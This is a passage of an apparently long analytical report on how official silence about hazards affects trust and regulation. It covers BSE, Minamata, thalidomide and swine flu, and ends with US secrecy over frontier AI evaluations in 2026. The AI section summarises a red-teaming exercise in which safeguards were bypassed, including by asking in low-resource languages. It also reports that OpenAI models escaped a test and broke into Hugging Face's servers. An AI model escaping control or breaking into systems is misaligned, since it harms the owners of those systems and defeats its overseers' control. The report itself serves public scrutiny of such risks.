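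There is little sign of a general collapse in trust in scientists worldwide. Cologna et al (2025) surveyed people in 68 countries and found that most respondents trusted scientists, although they rated scientists lower on openness than on integrity. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether a particular exposure did lasting harm, but these results are hard to reconcile with the view that each scandal permanently reduces trust in all experts.

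### Does distrust of one technology become distrust of others?

Survey evidence suggests that distrust can spread beyond the subject that first caused it. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that the way scientists and politicians had communicated about Covid had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. More of these 265 people complained that they could not understand what they were told (about 91 per cent) than felt that important information had been missing (about 61 per cent). The survey relied on people's own accounts of why they had changed their minds, and some may have been sceptical all along.

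Lower trust does not always change what people do. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science* reports an experiment that raised some participants' trust in science above that of others (d = 0.49). The more trusting group was no more willing to keep their distance or wash their hands, and was slightly less willing to wear masks or be vaccinated. In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, however, trust in the representative partly explained people's willingness to be vaccinated. Trust in the person giving the advice may matter more than a general attitude to science. If so, the main harm from exposing official silence is that people ignore the next warning from the same officials.

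### The harm and the deception

When official silence is exposed, people have reason to be angry both that something hurt them and that officials misled them about it. Only the trust lost over being misled is due to the silence, because an honest government would also have lost some trust over the harm.

The experiment by Batteux and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of overconfidence from the effect of bad news, because everyone received the same bad news about a vaccine after either a confident or a cautious announcement. Both groups lost trust, and the paper's test statistics imply that the loss was roughly 60 per cent larger after the confident announcement. Overconfidence therefore accounted for over a third of the trust that the confident speaker lost, and the cautious speaker would have lost the rest as well. The vaccine was disappointing but had hurt nobody, and there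 is no reason to expect the same split after a death.

Officials' behaviour can also change how dangerous people think something is. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) tested how people responded to invented news stories about an agency dealing with residents' worries about a hazard. Readers judged the risk to be greater when the story described public meetings full of distrust and controversy, although the information about the risk was the same. A poll that finds people frightened after official silence is exposed may therefore reflect their anger at officials as well as their fear of the hazard.

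The inquiry reported four and a half years after the British announcement, and that gap should help to distinguish the two effects. Trust in civil servants barely changed after the report, perhaps because being misled mattered little. But many people had already concluded in 1996 that ministers had misled them, so the report may only have confirmed what they believed. Most of the politicians it criticised had also lost office by then.

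The Japanese figures can't separate the disaster's effect on trust from the effect of the disclosures. Within about ten weeks, people had lived through the disaster and learned much of what the government and TEPCO had held back about it, and Edelman's next survey came after both.

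## Does silence bring stricter regulation later?

Governments tightened the rules after most of these silences, usually by taking responsibility for safety away from the body that promoted the industry. It is harder to show that the silence caused this, because people had also died or lost their homes. Comparisons with other technologies suggest that harm, or a narrow escape from it, makes rules stricter, while exposure of the silence mostly affects what kind of rules governments adopt. Exposure can also lead to restrictions on technologies unrelated to the original danger.

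### A separate regulator

Britain began reforming food regulation well before the BSE inquiry reported. The nutritionist Philip James gave Tony Blair a plan for a food agency on 8 May 1997, a week after Blair won the general election. James thought people had lost confidence partly because the agriculture ministry had a "dual responsibility" for protecting public health and sponsoring the farming and food industries. In the white paper that followed, *The Food Standards Agency* (1998), the government agreed that the two jobs needed "a clear separation".

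The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 and answers to Parliament through health ministers. It can publish its advice to them, and the white paper said ministers who rejected that advice would have to explain why. But the white paper also said the agency should "avoid raising unjustified alarm", so the government still worried about frightening people, though less than before.

Some of the new openness depended on ministers' promises. Nick Brown, the agriculture minister, told the Commons in 2001 that he would publish the scientific advice behind his own decisions, but could not answer for every other minister. David Heath, an opposition member, complained that the government had resisted amendments to its freedom of information bill that would have created a legal right to see such advice (Hansard).

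The European Union adopted a general food law in 2002. During the BSE crisis, the European Commission had relied on scientific advice mainly from British vets, and critics thought politics had influenced that advice, according to *Bio-objects' political capacity*. The new law created the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses risks but leaves decisions to politicians and officials. It also requires public authorities to inform people when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a food is dangerous. British ministers would have struggled to reconcile their campaign of reassurance with that duty, although it lets officials consider how serious the risk is.

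Japan rewrote its pollution laws in late 1970, two years after the government admitted what had caused Minamata disease. The older water law covered only certain polluted areas and aimed at "the mutual harmony of industries" as well as public health, according to the Ministry of the Environment's *Quality of the Environment in Japan 1993* (1993). Parliament passed all 14 of the government's pollution bills, according to the ministry's *Japanese Environmental Pollution Experience*. The new laws set nationwide limits on waste water and removed a clause that had tied environmental protection to economic growth. A new Environment Agency took over responsibility for water in 1971. Minamata was only one of the reasons for the new laws. Cadmium from a mine had poisoned villagers in Toyama, refineries were giving people asthma in Yokkaichi, and smog had made Tokyo schoolchildren ill that summer.

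After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced NISA, the nuclear regulator within the industry ministry, with a Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry. The new agency opened in September 2012 and introduced much stricter rules for power plants the following July, according to *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group. This is the clearest case of exposure leading to reform, because when parliament passed the law creating the agency, the public already knew that officials had left radiation forecasts unpublished and avoided the word "meltdown".

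The US Atomic Energy Commission fits the pattern less well. In 1974 Congress split it up, giving the licensing of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the research and weapons work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Most of the secrets about fallout came out several years later. Congress was responding to disputes over reactor safety, including whether emergency cooling systems would work, and to the oil crisis, which had created demand for an agency devoted to energy research. The split also left the weapons programme, whose fallout the Atomic Energy Commission had played down, largely in charge of its own safety.

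### Has the separation lasted?

Several of these governments have weakened the separation between regulator and promoter, though none has merged the two again. In 2010 a new British government moved nutrition policy in England and most food labelling from the Food Standards Agency to ministers' own departments. The agency kept food safety, the subject of the BSE scandal.

*Japanese Environmental Policy* (2016) finds that the environment was a major theme of national politics in only two periods after the war, the first of which peaked in 1970. Japan relaxed its limit on nitrogen dioxide in 1978 and did not pass a law on environmental impact assessment until 1997, but its Environment Agency became a full ministry in 2001. New institutions can therefore outlast the public anger that created them, though they may achieve less once it fades.

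Japan's nuclear regulator has shown some independence. In November 2024 it refused permission to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because there might be an active fault beneath it, the first refusal under the new rules. In January 2026 it halted its review of two reactors at Hamaoka after their owner admitted falsifying earthquake data, according to the Renewable Energy Institute's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* (2026). The institute campaigns for renewable energy, but the regulator's order is on record.

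However, the industry ministry has regained some influence. A 2023 law let it decide how long reactors may operate, which the safety rules had previously covered. One of the regulator's five commissioners voted against the change. In April 2026 the regulator also agreed to give power companies more time to build antiterrorism facilities. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026) reported that the five years allowed would start when a reactor begins operating instead of when the regulator approves its construction plan. Regulators can have good reasons to extend a deadline, so the extension is weaker evidence of industry influence than the 2023 law.

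The United States has gone further. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to amend its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. Supporters of these changes argue that excessive caution has deprived the country of a clean source of power. They may be right, but under these changes the safety regulator is again expected to consider the industry's growth, a practice Congress tried to end in 1974.

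### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

The European Union approved no new GM crops or foods between 1998 and 2004, although no law imposed this halt. Under the rules of the time, a product that one member state had accepted could go on sale across the union unless other member states objected. If they did, the member governments voted, and the Commission could decide if they failed to agree.

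In early 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the Commission had approved with little support from member states. France and Greece banned GM oilseed rape varieties in 1998, and approvals stopped at the expert level the same year. In June 1999 France, Greece, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the law changed. Scott reports in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that the Commission ended the halt on 19 May 2004 by approving an insect-resistant sweetcorn for food, after member governments had again failed to agree.

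Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to BSE. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, gives it an important but limited role. The crisis of March 1996 made people across Europe distrust food authorities. Late that year, unlabelled GM soya and maize arrived by ship from the United States, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. Greenpeace then began its first Europe-wide campaign on GM food. In February 1997, news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, increased unease about biotechnology. Supermarkets that had already lost customers' confidence over earlier food scares then began removing GM ingredients from their own products.

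The political scientist David Vogel gives BSE more weight, arguing in a 2012 book that the crisis was when Europe became more cautious than the United States about food, because politicians feared the public's reaction to another failure. LSE's *Book review* (2012) found this convincing for food safety but doubted that public opinion explained policy as well in Vogel's other cases.

*PABE Final report*, a study of focus groups in five countries, rejects the idea that people trusted regulators before BSE and stopped afterwards. Participants often mentioned BSE when discussing GM crops, but as one example among many, and they described the authorities' behaviour as normal. They were particularly suspicious of statements that there was "no scientific evidence" of harm, the kind of claim British ministers had made about beef. However, participants may have misremembered their earlier trust, and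 the researchers had no interviews with the same people from before 1996 to check against.

Differences between countries also count against a simple explanation, because the number of BSE cases in a country was a poor guide to its politics on GM crops. Portugal had one of the worst BSE epidemics outside Britain, yet Seifert found little opposition to GM crops there. There was opposition in Austria, which had no known cases at the time. From 1999 international campaigners tried the same methods in the United States, which also had no known cases then, and had little success. That fits Vogel's argument, but another possible reason is that American farmers were already growing GM crops on a large scale and had a strong interest in defending them.

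Some of the legal groundwork also predates the BSE crisis. *Technological Risks (GMO, Gene Editing), What Is the Problem With Europe?*, which is highly critical of European policy, points to a 1990 directive that made GM organisms a separate legal category. The directive later gave distrustful consumers an official name for what they wanted to avoid, and governments a procedure they could obstruct. BSE probably turned a cautious system into a blocked one, with help from campaigners, supermarkets and the arrival of unlabelled soya, but none of these researchers measures how much BSE contributed.

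The restrictions lasted longer than the general distrust. Nanowerk's *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010) describes a survey for the Commission which found that the crisis of confidence caused by BSE, infected blood and similar failures no longer dominated European attitudes to technology, but that views on GM food remained entrenched. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports that the share of people worried about GM ingredients fell from 63 per cent in 2005 to 27 per cent in 2019. But GM ingredients' rank among food risks barely changed, from seventh of 14 to eighth of 15, so much of the fall may come from a change in how the question was asked. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM law also covered crops made by gene editing, a technology that barely existed when ministers were assuring the public about beef.

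Scientific bodies have generally concluded that the GM foods on the market are as safe to eat as their conventional equivalents. If they are right, companies and farmers bore some of the consequences of an official silence that they had no part in and that concerned a different hazard.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Strict regulation can follow a disaster without any official silence. Thalidomide was a sedative, first sold in West Germany in 1957, that many women took for morning sickness. It damaged the developing limbs of unborn children, and more than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects.

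An American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the doctor reviewing the application, repeatedly found the safety data inadequate, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was concerned about reports of nerve damage in adults and asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. She had still not approved it when the German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. The American company had meanwhile given some 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, but the FDA knows of only 17 affected births in the United States.

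In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, and opponents had just stripped his bill of most of its force. After the story appeared, Congress restored much of that force and passed the bill unanimously in October. The law required companies to prove that a drug worked, wait for the FDA's explicit approval and get patients' consent to trials.

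Requiring proof that drugs work would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it was an effective sedative. Kefauver got the votes because of the disaster, but he had wanted the measure for other reasons, much as the BSE crisis helped Blair create an agency he had already planned. The new law also delayed access to important drugs. Congressional auditors later examined 14 of them and found that 13 had been available in Europe years before Americans could get them.

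The thalidomide case shows that strict rules can follow even when no official silence has been exposed, and the Windscale fire supports this. Britain set up a licensing system and an inspectorate for civil reactors in 1959 and 1960, almost thirty years before the government released the full report on the fire. The new system did not apply to the Atomic Energy Authority's sites, including Windscale. If the public had known in 1957 how badly prepared the operators were, that exemption might have been harder to defend.

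The two kinds of reform also differ in content. The drug law required better evidence from companies but did not split the FDA, which nobody had accused of serving the industry in this case. Separate regulators and duties to publish were more common after people learned that officials had withheld information. Silence seems to change less when there is no disaster. When NASA stopped trying to withhold its survey of pilots, Congress got a promise of the data but did not create a new regulator.

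### Asilomar and rules that were later relaxed

Regulation can also follow early openness, but openness may make the rules easier to change. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that the new bacteria might spread disease or cancer if they escaped. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments until scientists understood the danger better.

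About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. Experiments judged riskier would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed rules in June 1976 and prohibited some experiments.

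The publicity did cause alarm. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted Harvard's riskier experiments in 1976 while a panel of local residents studied the matter. The panel recommended extra safeguards, and the work went ahead the next year. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the technique, but none became law. Tests suggested that the weakened bacteria were much less dangerous than people had feared, and no researcher was known to have fallen ill. The institutes began relaxing their rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no federal approval.

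This was a better outcome for the technology than the European halt on GM crops, but several things besides openness could explain it. The danger never appeared, whereas BSE killed people. Scientists rather than the government raised the alarm, and they wrote most of the precautions for their own work. They also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so the meeting avoided some of the hardest arguments. Still, the rules contained an estimate of risk that researchers could test, and officials could loosen them without admitting that they had misled anyone. It was harder for British ministers to revise their claim that beef was safe.

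### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

A government that acts early can also do harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least 40 million people. According to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, experts took the outbreak seriously because new strains had previously appeared in small numbers at the end of one winter and caused an epidemic the next. Two popular theories of flu cycles also suggested a pandemic was due at about that time.

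One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly debated the idea, although the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed it during a break. They thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people began to fall ill. President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that the government would vaccinate everyone in the country. A British team had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, but the programme continued.

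The pandemic never came, but by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness that can cause paralysis, and six of the patients had died. The illness was affecting one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At that rate, the 40 million Americans vaccinated would have had 200 to 400 cases, when fewer than 40 would have been expected without the vaccine. Officials suspended the vaccination programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the total cost, including compensation, was roughly $225 million.

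Ford's decision looks less foolish beside the cost of a real pandemic. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. If C is the cost of a programme and L the loss it would prevent, the programme is worthwhile when the chance of a pandemic is greater than C/L. Ford asked Congress for $135 million, so on the figures of 1968

C/L = 135 / 3,900 ≈ 3.5%

At the final cost of $225 million, the break-even chance of a pandemic rises to nearly 6 per cent. If the vaccine could have prevented only half the loss, that chance doubles to about 12 per cent. These sums are not adjusted for inflation and include no separate value for lives saved or lost, but they show why sensible advisers could support the plan while thinking a pandemic unlikely.

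Most of the harm came from vaccinating people rather than from telling them about the virus. The government could have announced the outbreak, explained how uncertain the experts were and stored the vaccine. Storing it would also have been a gamble, because in 1957 a pandemic had arrived early and most of the vaccine came too late. But an open debate would have let Congress and the public choose between the two gambles. The programme was unusually public, but it still suffered because officials did not share their doubts.

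### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution often cite swine flu as typical. Hansen and Tickner tested that view in a review published by the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity because of a suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. They looked for this evidence first in international scientific reviews, then in national ones, then in individual papers.

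Only four of the 88 cases passed. Besides swine flu, they were the American warning label on the sweetener saccharin; restrictions on using radiation to kill germs in food; and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and scientists had not settled the question in another third. In most of the rest, no government had acted, critics had looked at only part of the risk, or the dispute was about the side effects of a precaution.

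Nuclear power was one of the rejected cases. Critics argued that exaggerated fear after Three Mile Island had stopped Americans from building reactors. Hansen and Tickner reply that no government had banned new ones, and that the decline had begun earlier for financial reasons. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident, power companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine.

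The review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken. The 88 were not a sample of all regulations, and most came from a handful of books and websites. The review's definition of a false alarm also excludes unsettled cases. If all the unsettled risks proved imaginary and governments had regulated them all, the share of false alarms could rise from under 5 per cent to more than a third. Nor does the definition cover rules that are far too strict for a small but real risk, a common complaint about regulation.

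The review leaves out some harmful alarms because governments resisted them. After a 1998 paper suggested a link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, many British parents refused it for their children. The review does not count this as a regulatory false alarm because health officials kept recommending the vaccine, but the fall in vaccination left children exposed to measles.

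Of the four confirmed cases, saccharin is the closest to a government simply telling people about a risk. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning it because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and instead required a label saying, accurately, that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Many people kept buying it. Scientists later found that it caused the rats' tumours through a process that did not seem to apply to humans, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

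## What has the US government said and withheld about frontier AI?

The US government tests frontier AI models, but in 2026 it stopped publishing the results. It has also refused to release its framework for reviewing new models before companies offer them to the public. President Donald Trump has called the idea of an AI catastrophe a hoax, yet his administration forced two of the most capable models off the market for more than two weeks. The files on AI are still closed, unlike those on beef, fallout and mercury, which courts and inquiries eventually opened. Much of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

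### The unpublished test of 2024

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI systems misbehave. This practice, called red-teaming, is meant to find weaknesses before somebody exploits them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Meta's Llama, a language model anyone can download, and a program that generates video avatars.

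The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama would explain how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The exercise also tested NIST's own guide to AI risks, and some of the guide's categories were reportedly too vague to use.

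NIST never published the report. One of the participants confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), adding only that it was January 2025 and that readers could draw their own conclusions. The evidence about motive is weaker. Unnamed people told WIRED that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, they withheld it before the new president's staff had asked them to. But a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Joe Biden too, which counts against a purely partisan explanation. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

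Representatives of the companies attended the exercise, so they presumably learned about the flaws in their own products, but other developers and customers did not. Officials could have had a good reason to leave out the exact wording of successful attacks, but WIRED's sources did not give that reason. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that called for the same kind of testing.

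### From safety to competition

Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's priorities at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that this did not mean dropping all safety concerns. He stated these priorities openly, but officials could tell from the speech which kind of finding their superiors would welcome.

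Later that year the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, created under Biden, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre continued to run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic worked with it voluntarily. It published some of its findings, including reports of serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

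### The order of 2 June 2026

In the spring of 2026 officials were worrying about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Hospitals and banks could use it to repair their systems, but criminals could also use it to break in. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the release of Mythos was part of the reason for an executive order Trump signed on 2 June.

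*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order by President Trump published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models could carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would then decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies could share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order made no provision for telling the public.

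The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to anyone else, and they would jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that the order largely extended companies' existing practices to more agencies.

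Trump's order gives the administration's main reason for secrecy, which is that advanced AI makes the country stronger but introduces "new national security considerations". However, the classified process covers only cyber capabilities. The order does not require anyone to classify tests of whether a model might help make a biological weapon, deceive its users or escape human control.

### The halt to published evaluations

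A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, and that it came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results within the government. Some officials reportedly complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

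White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal on the record that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. His office published the letter as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd accepted that the NSA had a role in testing and that foreign powers might steal American technology. But he asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings helped American developers and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

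Budd was responding to the press reports, so his letter does not confirm the instruction. But it weakens the explanation that officials only wanted to spare American companies embarrassment, since they could have done that and let the centre keep publishing its criticism of DeepSeek. National security or a struggle between agencies over who should be in charge would better explain a general halt.

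It is well established that the centre stopped publishing. The Associated Press reported this as fact in November, along with questions that members of Congress had begun asking in August. Accounts of who gave the instruction, and why, still rest on unnamed sources. The Journal's sources had described a pause while agencies carried out the order. The order's last deadline passed on 1 August, but the centre was still not publishing more than three months later.

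### Ninety minutes to withdraw two models

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's story, the administration took its most forceful action against an AI company. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, gave the company ninety minutes to comply with a directive covering Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit, notes that the government had never used this power to control access to an AI model.

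Export controls limit what foreigners may obtain, and the Brennan Center described the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. But everybody lost access, including Americans, presumably because Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in an hour and a half. Trusted partners chosen by government agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. The agencies did not publish the partners' names or say how they had picked them. The Bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to strengthen the models' security.

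The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the directive, so the directive does not prove that officials privately thought the models dangerous. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies for setting such limits.

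OpenAI's case makes it less likely that retaliation is the whole explanation. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, but in late June it also agreed, at the government's request, to give its newest models only to partners the government had vetted. Officials therefore seem to have been worried about people misusing these models, which tells us little about whether they fear that AI systems will escape human control.

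### The framework of August

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. On 3 August an unnamed White House official confirmed to the news site Axios that it was complete, but refused to describe it. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy quotes the remark in its complaint.

The next day officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. They said the government would not publish it, although they were also planning a public event to promote it, according to people who spoke to Semafor. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts or something else.

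The public knows the framework's contents only through Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, whose sources had been briefed on the meetings. They said that a covered model had to be closed, meaning that its maker does not let people download it, and had to combine state-of-the-art abilities with national security risks. The framework apparently does not define either term clearly. During the 30-day review, officials would keep the model in a secure facility, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Several offices would share the work. The framework excludes open models and expressly avoids restricting them after release.

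Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open models, took part in the meetings, though this does not show that Nvidia obtained the exclusion. Companies at the meetings could argue for changes to a text that their competitors, independent researchers and the public could not read.

People who otherwise disagree about AI criticised the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a group that favours light regulation, told Semafor that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

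The seven pages that officials are withholding set out a framework and may contain no evidence about what any model can do. If so, keeping them secret would not be official silence about a risk. The secrecy still matters, because outsiders cannot tell whether the government looks for a particular danger at all. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Protect Democracy complained that independent researchers studying the incident could not know whether the government's review tests for such behaviour.

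### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, asked four federal bodies for the framework, the participants' names and the scheme's legal authority. It made similar requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government set up in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), it pointed out that Trump's order had called for classifying only the method of deciding which models were covered.

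After three weeks, only Cairncross's office had addressed the substance of the requests, saying it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to make the agencies respond faster. The group argued that companies release new models every few weeks, so a reply on the usual timetable would come too late to influence any decision.

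Within two weeks, the White House science office released the first documents, 132 pages with almost all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they showed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Gary Marcus is a prominent critic of the AI industry, but Protect Democracy has published the pages, so anyone can check his description.

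Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and that month the two sides reached an agreement about it. On 30 October Cairncross's office nevertheless declined to produce the main documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. A small news site describes the refusal in more detail in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. An index listed each record without revealing its contents:

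| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

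In the accompanying letter, officials wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". In August, however, the White House official had implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the national security exemption in the freedom of information law covers only properly classified material. Perhaps the White House official was imprecise, or only part of the document is secret, although the government maintains that it cannot release any part separately. Officials may also have classified it after the request arrived, which American rules allow in limited circumstances. A judge could ask them which explanation is correct, but no court seems to have ruled on the point by early November.

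The government has a more ordinary case for withholding the messages about trusted partners. It says it worked from companies' confidential customer lists, which businesses routinely expect officials to protect. But the first message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were already approving who could use a new model while the rules were still being written.

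The government identifies the May draft order as the record covering its legal authority. Officials withheld that order too, so the public still does not know which law they think permits the scheme.

### "HOAX"

By September the heads of the leading AI companies were asking the government to do more. On the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue goals with little supervision) like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers should slow down.

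The next day, on his way home from Ireland, Trump told reporters that he would not play down concerns about AI and that there would be "more good than bad" from it, according to ABC7 New York's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). The article only paraphrases the denial, so his exact words are uncertain. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States was well ahead.

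On Monday 14 September he was much less guarded. He wrote on social media that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that only China was happy about it.

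In the same series of posts, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He was therefore dismissing the dangers of AI while boasting of having protected people from them. His description of the hoax included "all other things bad", which on a plain reading covers the cyberattacks that his own order was meant to prevent. That wording makes it harder for him to say that the hoax was only the story of machines taking over, and that in June he had dealt with the practical problem of foreigners getting powerful software. Without it, his position could have been consistent, since many people who doubt that AI could destroy humanity still worry about hacking.

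He did give reasons for doubting the warnings. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and suggested that the people demanding guardrails had also been wrong about climate change. Speaking to him by telephone during a podcast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that there was too much alarm. Nvidia sells the chips AI companies run on, so Huang had an obvious interest in playing down the warnings. The companies asking for regulation have interests too, since strict rules can keep out smaller competitors.

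Vance made that argument more carefully on the same day. He said the administration was "concerned" about AI and there were "obviously risks", but it felt strange to have so many companies begging for regulation. He compared their request to a Trojan horse. Unlike Trump, whose posts denied the risk altogether, Vance acknowledged it and gave a reason for caution about regulation that listeners could weigh.

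### Renaming and reorganisation

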